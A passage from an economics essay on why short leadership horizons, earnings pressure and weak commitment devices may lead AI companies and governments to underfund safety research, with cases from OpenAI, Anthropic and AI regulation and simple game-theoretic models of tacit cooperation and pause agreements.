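| 20% | 65% | 175% |

Investors expect these cuts and allow for them when they value the company. Suppose the manager selling 5% makes cuts of $10 million every year, which cost $12.7 million the year after. Investors know that earnings are $2.7 million lower than they would be without the cuts. If she stopped cutting this year, earnings would be $10 million below what investors expected. They would take the shortfall as bad news, and the company's value would fall by $50 million. So she keeps cutting, although she deceives nobody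 and the company would be worth more if she had never started.

Stein suggests several reasons a manager might expect to sell shares. Her company may need to issue new ones to raise money, or she may fear a takeover that forces her to sell her own at the market price. The takeover case connects his model to the out-of-office weight, λ. Suppose a founder cares only about money and loses both her company and her shares in a takeover. If the price included what her safety research would later earn the company, she would receive her part of that value, and λ would be 1 for those earnings. If buyers couldn't see the research, they would pay her nothing for it. The risk of a takeover therefore discourages hidden investment much more than visible investment.

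AI safety research is often hidden in this sense. American companies normally report research and development as a single total, so a manager could move computing power from alignment to product research without changing the reported figure. A reliable separate figure for safety would help investors see whether strong results came from such a cut or from a good year.

Stein gives a suggestive example from Analog Devices, a semiconductor company that began funding outside technology firms in 1980. At first, the company's reported profits did not include those firms' running losses. After an accounting change in 1985 they did, and the company's yearly investment in them fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its in-house research kept growing. This is only one company, and other things could have caused the fall.

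### Earnings targets and workplace injuries

Stein warns that accounting data can't easily test his theory, because the spending most at risk doesn't appear in the accounts. Researchers have therefore asked executives directly and looked for side effects.

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2004) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20 for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*. They found that 78% would give up economic value for smooth earnings, and 55% would avoid starting a very profitable project if it meant missing analysts' earnings forecast for the quarter. One of the researchers was surprised that executives admitted to changing real business decisions instead of adjusting the accounts (quoted in Duke's Fuqua School of Business, *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*).

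These answers don't measure how much value the executives would give up, because postponing a project for a month and closing a laboratory would both count. The survey also took place in late 2003, soon after the Enron scandal, when executives may have been unusually wary of accounting tricks.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied how pressure to meet earnings forecasts affects safety. They matched American workplace injury records from 2002 to 2011 with the earnings of 868 firms, which gave them 35,350 yearly records for individual stores, factories and other sites. They focused on firms that met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts, since these were the most likely to have strained to do so.

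*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), the researchers' summary of their study, reports that injury rates at these firms were about 12% higher than at others. Injuries were more common where such firms had cut discretionary spending, which can include training and oversight, and where employees were producing more. The link was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and among firms with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Managers seem to protect safety better when they would soon face consequences for neglecting it.

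Catastrophic AI risk creates few immediate costs for developers. Insurers could create one by charging a company higher premiums when it takes more risk, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes (its author, Cristian Trout, works for an AI insurance company). But Anthropic has told investors that damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large for it to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

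Investors' attention can also make workplaces safer. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) finds that firms followed by more analysts have lower injury rates, and that their managers are more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. Managers may make cuts to reach a target they would otherwise narrowly miss, while regular scrutiny may discourage such cuts. Scrutiny may do less to protect alignment research, because few analysts could judge whether a year of it had gone well, whereas they can count injuries.

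### Research in a chief executive's last years

If expecting to leave discourages long-term investment, chief executives should cut research before they retire. Dechow and Sloan (1991) tested this on companies in research-intensive industries in *Executive incentives and the horizon problem*. According to a later presentation of the work, *Executive Compensation and Horizon Incentives* (2012), chief executives spent less on research and development in their final years, but the reductions were smaller if they owned shares, as one would expect if shares raise the out-of-office weight. The reductions did not appear to be connected with poor company performance.

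Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy expected chief executives to cut research and advertising before leaving, but *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?* reports that this spending tended to be largest in their final years. Murphy and Jerold Zimmerman argued in 1993 that poor performance explains the cuts found in other studies, because a struggling company both reduces its research and replaces its leader.

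Chief executives' fixed-term contracts offer a cleaner comparison because everyone knows the end date in advance. strategy+business describes a study in which investment was 8% lower in the second-to-last year of the contract than in the year before, and fell another 9% in the last year, for a total drop of about 16%. Some of the decline may reflect new chief executives starting many projects when they arrive.

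Boards may also prevent the cuts. *R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem* points out that shareholders can see a company's total research spending, and cites evidence that pay committees adjust a chief executive's contract near retirement to discourage her from cutting that spending. A committee could do the same for safety research only if it knew how much the company was spending on it.

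### Are investors really impatient?

*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared listed American companies with similar private ones, which the researchers assumed were under less short-term pressure. The private-company database covered about 300,000 firm-years between 2001 and 2011 (Asker and Ljungqvist, *Public Companies Exhibit Investment Myopia*). Listed companies invested substantially less and responded less to new opportunities, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news. Investor pressure would explain this, but so would a tendency for companies to list after their best opportunities have passed.

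The finance economist Steven Kaplan doubts that such effects do much harm overall. In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), he notes that critics have accused companies of short-termism for decades. If companies had neglected good investments for that long, their profits should have suffered, yet American profits were near record levels. Venture capitalists should also have earned unusually high returns by funding the projects that listed companies passed up, but since the late 1990s they generally had not.

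The law professor Mark Roe makes a similar case in *Missing the Target* (2022). American companies' research spending has risen over time. Their spending on buildings and equipment has weakened, but such spending has also weakened in other rich countries that depend less on the stock market. Investors also pay high prices for technology companies whose profits lie far in the future.

Some economists go further and argue that pressure from investors is healthy. Michael Jensen, whose view Stein discusses, thought it stopped managers from wasting shareholders' money on projects they liked. Jensen also pointed out that share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investments. Stein accepts that this shows investors aren't impatient, but managers may still be. A manager who accepts only projects that return at least 45% will please investors whenever she announces one, even if she is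 rejecting other worthwhile projects.

Kaplan and Roe give good reason to doubt that investors refuse to fund anything with delayed returns. But their evidence concerns investments that would have made money for shareholders. If a company neglects safety research that mainly protects the public, its profits don't fall, and its total research spending may still rise because it is building more capable systems. Investors' patience with distant profits is therefore weak evidence of whether they will pay for safety.

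### Founders who are hard to remove

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* quotes John Downer, who studies catastrophic technologies, on why organisations neglect very rare accidents. He argues that managers hold their positions for only a few years and that company strategy has to satisfy investors every quarter. The first reason fits hired managers better than founders of AI companies such as Mark Zuckerberg, who holds a majority of the votes at Meta.

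Anthropic's founders kept similar control when the company listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. They have 50.1% of the votes on most matters through the single share described earlier. International Business Times reports that this arrangement starts to end only if, for 90 consecutive days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds the share. A 450-day transition then follows, so a successor would have almost 18 months' notice in total.

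Suppose a company has seven founders, and each has a 10% chance of leaving every year, independently of the others. After four years, the chance that a given founder has left is 34%, but the chance that fewer than three remain is only 5%. After ten years, the figures are 65% and 54%. On these invented numbers, fear of losing control could hardly explain a refusal to fund a four-year research programme, though it might matter for a longer one. The risk would be higher if founders left together, as they could after a serious quarrel.

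The founders as a group are more secure in their positions than any single executive. They could replace the chief executive, and a head of research who depends on his support might then lose her budget.

### Selling shares while keeping control

Voting control protects the founders from dismissal, but they still have reason to care about the share price because they and their staff own shares and may want to sell some.

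Most existing Anthropic shareholders must wait up to 180 days before selling, and the founders and other large holders up to 365 days, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. In Stein's model, the temptation to cut hidden investment would be strongest shortly before these waiting periods end. The company set the end dates in advance, so researchers could later check whether safety teams lost staff or computing power as those dates approached.

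The temptation also depends on which numbers investors watch. Stein expects less pressure on start-ups, whose current earnings reveal little about products they haven't developed yet, and more as a company matures. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, while its revenue grew by 47%. Investors still paid $83 a share, more than the $70 to $78 the company had proposed. They seem to care more about growth than current profit. That makes it easier to pay for safety staff, but not to give researchers computing power that would otherwise serve customers, because doing so slows growth.

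A company with plenty of cash is under less pressure to impress investors before its next share sale. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It expected about $79.4 billion from its IPO, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and sold another $26 billion of shares privately. The total is about $237 billion, before any spending since September. However, its commitments to buy and lease computing power and other infrastructure come to about $895 billion, according to The Tech Portal, with $69.8 billion due within a year.

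Anthropic can therefore meet its commitments comfortably for a year, but its cash covers only about a quarter of the total. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or new shareholders. If sales disappoint in 2028, the company might have to raise money when a research programme started in 2026 is halfway through.

Start-up founders whose control is not protected are in a weaker position. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that a start-up that fails to grow as promised can lose its backers, and may then close or sell itself to owners who push harder for growth. Safety spending that slows growth can therefore increase a founder's risk of losing control. Suppose a safety research programme costs 10 and slows growth enough to raise that risk by two percentage points. If control is worth 300 to the founder, the added risk costs her 6 in expectation, so the programme's full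 cost to her is 16.

This extra deterrent is strongest for founders who care most about safety. A founder who expects a reckless successor has more to lose from a takeover, so she may put off safety research today to keep control of later decisions. She can repeat this argument every year, but it is sound only if her control eventually leads to safety work that her successor wouldn't have done.

Falling behind technically can have a similar effect. The leading AI model usually keeps its place for only weeks or months, and a company that falls behind may lose customers and researchers even if its founders keep voting control. A founder whose job is secure for a decade can therefore still make decisions as though she had only a few months to prove herself.

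### OpenAI's compute promise and its board crisis

OpenAI's superalignment team is the best-documented case of long-term safety research losing support inside an AI company. OpenAI promised the team 20% of its 2023 computing power over four years, but did not specify how much it would provide each year.

Those terms made the promise easy to postpone. A manager could refuse a request this month and still intend to honour the promise in 2026. Waiting would also shrink the commitment relative to the company's size. If, for illustration, OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, 20% of the 2023 total would be 6.7% of the total a year later and 0.7% after three years. Meanwhile, paying customers wanted the same machines. In mid-November 2023 OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its paid version of ChatGPT for about a month because it couldn't keep up with demand.

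On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board did not mention safety spending in its statement. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to take the offer unless the board resigned, and Altman was back within five days. Employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at roughly $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. This gave them a financial reason to want him back, although many also admired him.

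The board had full legal authority to choose the chief executive, and its independent directors had no stake in the company. It still lost control in less than a week because it depended on people who could leave. Formal appointment rules may therefore be a poor guide to how long an incumbent will stay in charge.

Employees can also protect safety research by threatening to quit. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes how valuable staff can use this threat to win safety measures up to some total cost. Because they work inside the company, they can choose the most useful measures and check that the company carries them out. But a company responding to the public or to poorly informed employees will adopt whatever measures satisfy them, which may do little to reduce risk. The threat also stops working once the employees who made it have left.

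Ilya Sutskever, who led the superalignment team with Jan Leike, had voted as a board member to remove Altman. He then joined the employees' demand for Altman's return, but lost his board seat. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team ten months into its four-year plan. Leike wrote publicly that safety had come second to new products, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power in the preceding months.

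A change of chief executive can't explain this outcome, because Altman ran the company both when it made the promise and when it disbanded the team. But the position of the people who wanted the research most did change. Sutskever's loss of influence may be why the team lacked computing power, but Fortune's sources said the team had never received the promised amount, which suggests that the shortage began before he lost influence. Dated records of the team's requests would help to settle the question. If managers were already refusing requests in September 2023, demand for computing power or simple postponement is a better explanation than the board crisis.

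Developers publish little about their safety budgets, so outsiders have to rely on episodes like this one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* adds indirect evidence from a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts said that safety research should have higher or much higher priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the examples of safety research included everyday harms such as biased decisions, which suggests that they considered work on catastrophic risk the most neglected. But they were judging the whole field, and most had no access to any company's budget.

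### What Anthropic's delays can prove

Developers can also invest in safety by slowing down, and the lost sales can be much larger than a research budget. Anthropic's delay in training a new model over security concerns, mentioned earlier, suggests that it was willing to give up some revenue, but doesn't show that its leaders were thinking many years ahead.

Suppose releasing a model now carries a 10% chance of a security failure within three months, which would cost the company 100. Fixing the problem first would cost 6 in lost sales but save 10 on average, so even a chief executive who planned to leave at the end of the year would order the fix. Delaying a release to fix a known security weakness usually protects the company soon enough that the people who ordered the delay are still in charge when the benefit arrives.

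Dario Amodei's call for companies to slow down, by contrast, depends on later benefits. In a September 2026 essay quoted in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026), he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time for alignment research. Someone who cared only about the next few quarters would have no reason to want the delay. At the listing, he said the aim was to improve the industry whether or not Anthropic was winning. If he means it, his out-of-office weight is close to 1.

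Anthropic's plans are more conditional than the essay. Mowshowitz reads its filing to investors as ruling out slowing down alone, apart from a promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. In his reading, Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI research. He thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in the filing. A patient company could also refuse to slow down alone if it believed that rivals would overtake it, so refusing to do so doesn't reveal a short horizon either.

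On the day of the listing, Amodei made a promise without that condition. According to Hindustan Times, he said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe and under human control, and would not bend to business or political pressure. The founders have enough votes to keep this promise even if every other shareholder objects, so nobody could blame outside investors if the company broke it.

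A delay would be more telling if no recent incident had prompted it, a rival was ahead, and the company gave the freed computing power to alignment research instead of its next product. The founders would lose money and might lose ground to competitors, and most of the benefit would come too late to improve the next set of results.

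## Which promises of future spending bind

A leader can promise that safety spending will continue after she leaves, but her successor will decide whether to keep the promise. Some promises hold because breaking them is illegal or expensive. Others can hold without a court or contract if each leader expects to lose more from ending the arrangement than she saves by skipping a payment.

### Cooperation without an enforcer

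In an invented example, two groups are equally likely to govern each year. The group in power can spend a budget of c on a shared safety programme or on its own priorities. A year of the programme gives each group a benefit of b the year after. With b = 0.8, c = 1 and a discount factor of δ = 0.9, an incumbent that funds the programme gives up 1 for a benefit worth 0.72 to itself. The planner would fund it, because the benefit to both groups together is worth 1.44.

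Now suppose that incumbents fund the programme every year until one of them fails to, and that nobody pays again after that. Paying costs the incumbent c − δb this year. In return the programme continues, and in each later year she expects a benefit worth δb and an even chance of having to pay c. She pays if

δ(δb − c/2)/(1 − δ) ≥ c − δb

which simplifies to

δ ≥ c/(b + c/2)

Here the threshold for δ is 0.77, and an incumbent with δ = 0.9 is well above it. If she skips a payment, she saves 0.28 but forfeits future cooperation worth 1.98, so she would pay even if the other group had only a 14% chance of detecting a missed payment. This kind of cooperation can't occur in a Markov perfect equilibrium, where players ignore past conduct.

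The threat of ending cooperation deters an incumbent less if she expects cooperation to restart soon, and both groups would gain by restarting it. If it resumed after one year without payments, she would lose only 0.20 from the break, so she would skip the payment. With a two-year break she would lose 0.38, which is enough to deter her from skipping it.

The arrangement also works only if those involved expect it to continue. A yearly chance that a new generation of AI makes the programme worthless has the same effect as extra impatience. With δ = 0.9, cooperation survives if that chance is below about 15% a year. A fixed end date is worse, because nobody pays in the last year, so nobody has a reason to pay in the year before, and so on back to the start.

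### Leaders who never return

A leader who will never return to office can still have a reason to cooperate if she cares what happens after she leaves. Suppose she has an even chance of losing office each year, can't return, and values the programme as much after leaving as before. The threshold falls from 0.77 to 0.65, because she stops paying when she leaves but keeps benefiting from what her successors pay for. She has this reason to cooperate only if her successors would end the programme because of something she did, and a new leader may see no reason to do that.

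If an officeholder stops caring about the benefits once she leaves, the threat of ending cooperation can't make her spend. Spending 1 this year gives her an even chance of enjoying the benefit, and that chance is worth only 0.36 to her. She would face the same loss by cooperating in any later year in office, so she loses nothing if cooperation ends.

Groups that may return to power fall between these cases. If they give the programme's benefits a weight of λ while out of office, the threshold becomes

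δ ≥ 2c/(b(1 + λ) + c)

With δ = 0.9, cooperation requires λ to be at least 0.53. If λ is 0.25 or less, even a perfectly patient group won't pay. Tacit cooperation is therefore more plausible between two parties that both fear an AI catastrophe than between hired chief executives who succeed one another at a company.

### When turnover helps cooperation

The next table varies how often power changes hands, with λ back at 1.

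| Chance that the incumbent stays each year | Lowest δ at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| 0% (power always alternates) | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.77 |
| 80% | 0.83 |
| 95% | 0.92 |
| 100% | None |

Cooperation is harder when the incumbent is secure in office. If she stops paying, she can spend the money on her own priorities whenever she governs, and security means she governs more often in the years that matter most to her. An incumbent who governed forever would pay every bill herself.

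*Power fluctuations and political economy* (Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski, 2011) proves a similar result in a much more general model. Everyone works, and the governing group decides how to divide what they produce. If it takes everything, the other groups stop working, and from then on each group consumes only what it produces while in power. By the paper's formula, with two groups and δ = 0.9, a group that breaks the deal can then expect the equivalent of 5.1 years in power if its persistence is 60%, and 6.4 if it is 90%. Under the best agreements, each group's income is the same whoever governs, so keeping the deal is worth the same at any persistence. Higher persistence therefore only makes breaking the deal more attractive, and fewer of these agreements survive.

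This contradicts the common view, associated with the economist Mancur Olson, that a secure ruler looks after a country better than one who expects to lose power soon. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that this view assumes people can be rewarded only while they hold power. When former rulers can still share in the benefits, turnover encourages compromise. However, the researchers study the best agreements the groups could sustain and don't show that real groups find them. They also note that a group in power may lose from more frequent turnover, so it may resist reforms that everyone would have chosen before knowing who would govern.

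The earlier models of debt and investment mostly leave out rewards and punishments for past conduct. Much of the disagreement over whether turnover is harmful comes from this omission. An incumbent who expects to lose office has less reason of her own to invest, but she also depends more on how her rivals will treat her.

According to *Political Competition and the Limits of Political Compromise*, stronger competition helps parties restrain their spending if they can't affect what the next government inherits, but it may make their compromise collapse if they can issue debt. Running down safety capital could have the same effect as debt, because the loss lasts for years even if the next government wants to resume cooperation at once.

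*A Theory of Political Compromise*, by Dixit, Grossman and Gul, studies two parties that repeatedly divide a fixed sum while their political strength rises and falls. The published version, *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), finds that the governing party's share depends partly on whether it has been stronger at any point since it last took office. Presumably it had to receive more at its peak, when it was most tempted to take everything, and the agreement lets it keep some of that gain. The paper also finds that constitutional supermajority rules can reduce compromise. A party protected by such a rule has less to fear from its opponents, and so perhaps less reason to share while it governs. Entrenching a safety budget against repeal could therefore weaken the willingness to compromise that would otherwise protect other safety work.

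### What it takes to break a promise

Most governments use more than goodwill to make promises of future spending last. The table compares the main methods. The entries are generalisations, and the details vary between countries.

| Device | Who can undo it | How quickly | What undoing it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A later legislature | Months or years | A public vote, and a deal with anyone who can block the bill |
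| Multi-year budget | The legislature, or officials who delay payments | Weeks to a year | Little for unspent money, more after contracts are signed |
| Endowment | Its trustees or a court | Years, if the trustees resist | Lawsuits |
| Independent agency | The legislature, or whoever appoints its head | Months for its leadership, longer for its powers | Lost expertise and public criticism |
| Fiscal rule | The legislature, sometimes only by a large majority | One budget cycle or more | Lenders may demand higher interest |
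| Liability and compulsory insurance | The legislature | Months or years | Opposition from victims and insurers |
| International agreement | Any member that leaves | Often a year's notice | Other members may stop complying |

A statute is harder to reverse than an executive order like the one that Trump revoked on his first day. But a law that creates a programme doesn't guarantee its funding, and a hostile legislature can cut the budget to nothing without repealing the law. Multi-year budgets only partly solve this. In the United States, Congress can cancel money that agencies have not yet committed. In Britain, spending reviews set plans for several years, but Parliament still approves the money every year. Signing contracts early protects researchers more than announcing a large total.

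An endowment offers the strongest protection because the money has already left the incumbent's budget, but it is also the most expensive promise for her. At an interest rate of 4%, a fund that pays 10 a year forever needs 250 today. A law requiring governments to spend 10 a year from next year costs her much less, because her opponents may have to pay. A party with even odds of governing, δ = 0.9 and λ = 0.2 for ordinary spending would count all those later payments as a cost of only 54. Incumbents therefore have reason to prefer promises that later leaders must pay for, even though later leaders have most reason to break them.

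A government can give the decision to an independent agency with different incentives. Hepburn, Helm and Mash (2004), in *Time-inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation*, consider a government that promises a high carbon tax so that companies will invest in clean technology. Once they have invested, the government is tempted to cut the tax to lower energy prices and win votes. Companies foresee this and don't invest. The paper proposes an environmental policymaker as independent as a central banker. An AI regulator could similarly promise faster approval to developers that invest in safety, and developers would find the promise easier to believe if ministers couldn't withdraw it after the money was spent.

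According to Felli's *Essays on Fiscal Rules*, fewer than ten countries had a fiscal rule before the 1990s, but more than 90 did in 2015. Most of these rules limit borrowing or spending, so they don't protect safety research and may encourage a finance ministry to cut it. To protect that research, a rule would have to set a minimum level of spending on it, such as a fixed share of a technology ministry's budget.

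### Making the present manager pay

Liability may not influence a manager who will have left by the time of the accident, or a company that couldn't pay for the damage. Suppose a developer with assets of 200 has a 2% yearly chance of causing harm worth 1,000. The expected harm is 20, but the developer expects to pay only 4, because a court can't take more than the developer owns. A safety measure that costs 6 and halves the risk would save the developer only 2, so it doesn't buy it.

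Compulsory insurance can change this. If the insurer covers all the harm and charges a premium equal to the expected loss, the measure cuts this year's premium from 20 to 10, so the developer buys the measure. The manager doesn't have to care about her successor, because the developer saves the money while she is still in charge. But if the insurer charges every developer the same premium, the measure saves the developer nothing, and insurance makes it more careless than it was without cover.

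*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* treats the outcome as depending on which of these two effects is stronger. For AI, it recommends a narrow insurance mandate for catastrophic risks, preferably with a specialised insurer that the developers own jointly, and a ban on developers insuring themselves through subsidiaries. A joint insurer could also fund safety research that benefits the whole industry. This would protect research with delayed benefits from the departure of any one chief executive, though the insurer's managers might still prefer measures that reduce claims soon.

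### The price of rigidity

Binding a successor also stops her from responding to information that emerges after the promise. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies how much freedom to leave a later decision-maker who knows more but gives too much weight to the present. The paper applies its model mainly to personal savings, but also to constitutions that limit government spending.

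Suppose an incumbent divides 100 between present needs and safety capital. The urgency of present needs, θ, varies from 0.5 to 1.5, with every value equally likely, and only she can observe it. Citizens want her to maximise

θ ln(present spending) + ln(safety capital)

but she multiplies the second term by β. When needs are least urgent, citizens want her to invest 67, and when they are most urgent, 40. With β = 0.6 she would invest 55 and 29. Citizens can't simply order her to invest the right amount, because she would always claim that present needs were urgent. They can set a minimum.

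| Incumbent's β | Best minimum investment | How often it forces her to invest more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None needed | Never |
| 0.8 | 44 | 50% of the time |
| 0.6 | 48 | 86% of the time |
| 0.5 | 50 | Always |

With β = 0.6, the minimum makes her invest 48 even in the worst emergency, when citizens would want only 40. This is the drawback of a rule that stops her from investing too little the rest of the time. As her bias grows, the best rule leaves her less freedom, and eventually none.

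Amador and colleagues find that the best arrangement always includes a minimum, and that a minimum is enough if needs vary in a certain way, as they do in this example. *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, by Ambrus and Egorov, corrects two of the original paper's results and shows that the best arrangement sometimes also includes deliberate waste, such as a costly procedure required before spending more on present needs. Halac and Yared extend the model to shocks that persist from one period to the next, such as a long recession. Felli and Facundo Piguillem find that rules should be stricter where governments change often and weaker where governments need to respond to shocks.

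These models concern how much to invest, but in AI safety the kind of work that is useful can also change, and a promise to fund one method may last longer than the method stays useful. Suppose a law fixes spending on one research method for five years, and each year there is a 30% chance that the method becomes useless. On average, about 55% of the money does some good. If a government without the law would spend half as much but always choose a useful method, the law is slightly better. If the yearly chance is 40% instead, only about 46% of the money does any good, and the law is worse.

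A leader could instead fix the total spent on safety research and let researchers choose the methods. But the looser the definition of safety research, the easier it is for a successor to count product work towards that total, so someone outside the budget-holder's control needs to decide what counts. Training researchers and basic measurement science are safer to commit to in detail than tests of a single model, because they lose their value more slowly.

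### What Anthropic and OpenAI have bound

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development of more dangerous models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

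The promise was easy to undo because Anthropic's board could amend the policy, no outsider could sue to enforce it, and the main damage was to the company's reputation. Dario Amodei ran the company throughout, so turnover can't explain the change.

The change may have been a sensible response to competition from more careless rivals, or it may have been a case of giving in to the temptation that the promise was supposed to resist. Outsiders have the same problem as the citizens in the example, because the people who judge whether circumstances justify an exception also gain from it. A company could make an exception credible by stating it in advance and letting independent evaluators decide whether it applies. Amodei's promise on the day of the listing, to take as long as safety requires, also lacks an independent judge.

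The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect a majority of Anthropic's board, is harder to undo than the policy. Anthropic said in 2023, however, that a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement. The trust also commits nobody to a budget, and it did not prevent the removal of the pledge. A future board could cut long-term research without breaking any rule, and the trustees' remedy would be to choose different directors later. That remedy is more useful against a slow decline than when a research team could break up within months.

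OpenAI's foundation comes closer to an endowment, because a later chief executive of the company can't take back the foundation's wealth. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation held about 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and could appoint the company's directors. It also announced a $25 billion commitment covering health and protection against AI risks.

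But the foundation's directors can decide how much goes to AI safety and when, and nearly all of them also sat on the company's board when the arrangement began. The commitment set no yearly amounts, so it is as easy to postpone as the company's earlier promise of computing power. Most of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so it would have far less to spend if the company lost half its value, perhaps after the kind of accident that makes safety research urgent. Selling shares early and putting the money in a separate research fund with its own trustees would make the promise much harder to reverse.

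### Duties that start later

Legislators often pass laws whose costs begin years later. The delay makes these laws easier to pass but gives opponents time to change them before anyone has paid.

The European Union's AI Act took effect in August 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that a law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and, for some systems, 2 August 2028. Companies learned that the postponement was final only six days before the original deadline.

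The EU had a reason for the delay, because the technical standards that companies would have used to comply were not ready. If legislatures could never move a deadline, they would sometimes force companies to follow rules that nobody could yet apply. But postponement also rewards companies that did not prepare. Suppose preparing now costs 10 and preparing at the last minute costs 14. A company that sees more than a 29% chance that the EU will drop the duty can expect to save money by waiting. If many companies wait, legislators will face another deadline that few companies are ready to meet.

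Illinois has scheduled audits of AI developers to begin in 2028. Every seat in the state's House of Representatives was up for election in November 2026, so legislators who did not pass the law will have a chance to weaken it before the first audit. Whether the audits encourage safety work before 2028 depends partly on what they examine. A developer can write a policy document in the month before an audit. But if auditors ask for years of records, or for staff who can explain how a safety system developed, managers in 2026 and 2027 have to start early. An audit of only present conduct could encourage those managers to leave the work to whoever runs the company in 2028, like the leaders described earlier who waited for a legal deadline.

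The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force. Any company that signed it can abandon it immediately, and so can the next president. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and it calls for internal controls and outside auditors, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

*Inefficient Policies in the Green Transition* (Dodyk, 2024) shows how even a non-binding target, such as a promise of net-zero emissions, can come true because people expect it to. If companies believe that a carbon tax is coming, they invest in cleaner production. They then have less reason to oppose the tax, so a later government can pass it. This happens only if polluters' initial political pressure isn't too strong and the policymaker cares enough about the climate. Otherwise companies expect the target to fail,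 don't invest, and keep the power to block the tax.

The accord could work in the same way if developers expected compulsory audits later and hired auditors now. Audits could also help the companies cooperate tacitly. In the example with two groups, an incumbent pays because others might find out if she doesn't. An auditor who reports only to the company's board does little to support this cooperation, because rivals can't respond to a failure they never hear about.

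### International agreements and growing compute

Leaving an international agreement can be quick too. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 under a new president, and left again in January 2026 after the previous president returned to office. Other members kept their commitments, so cooperation continued, whereas in the two-group example it would end if one group left.

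An agreement to pause AI development is more fragile, because one country's secret progress can directly threaten the other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind. Both stop research on more capable AI but continue safety research. Their capabilities stay fixed, while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the follower secretly restarts at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it restarts after one year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover a breach and respond, even though the visible gap in capabilities stays the same.

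In Gan's example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1 if both race. A country that breaks out undetected gets 3.2, and one that is caught in time ends up in the race. If p is the chance of being caught, keeping the agreement is better when

2.5 ≥ p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2

so p has to be at least 32%. Inspections that produce findings at an average rate of m per month catch a breach within w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). The countries therefore need

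m ≥ 0.383/w

As w shrinks, the countries have to inspect more intensively. Each unit of m costs each country 27, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither will pay for m above 0.056. The m needed to deter cheating reaches that limit when w is 6.9 months, in month 18.9 of the pause. After that, inspections that would deter cheating cost more than the countries gain by cooperating instead of racing.

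| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The agreement also requires equal safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never starts |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never starts |

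The model stops applying at the third figure, because the planned 36-month pause would then end before a breach could succeed. Equal safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, which gives both countries more to lose. In this model, a commitment to safety spending therefore helps sustain the agreement that contains it.

Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs for illustration, and they largely determine the dates. The example also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in the underlying scenario a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still reach the most advanced level of AI before the follower. When Gan uses that scenario's 80% risk of catastrophe in a race, the agreement holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before then, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather accept a breach than restart, so its threat to restart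 does not deter a breach. Repeated renewals, which the model leaves out, could make cooperation easier.

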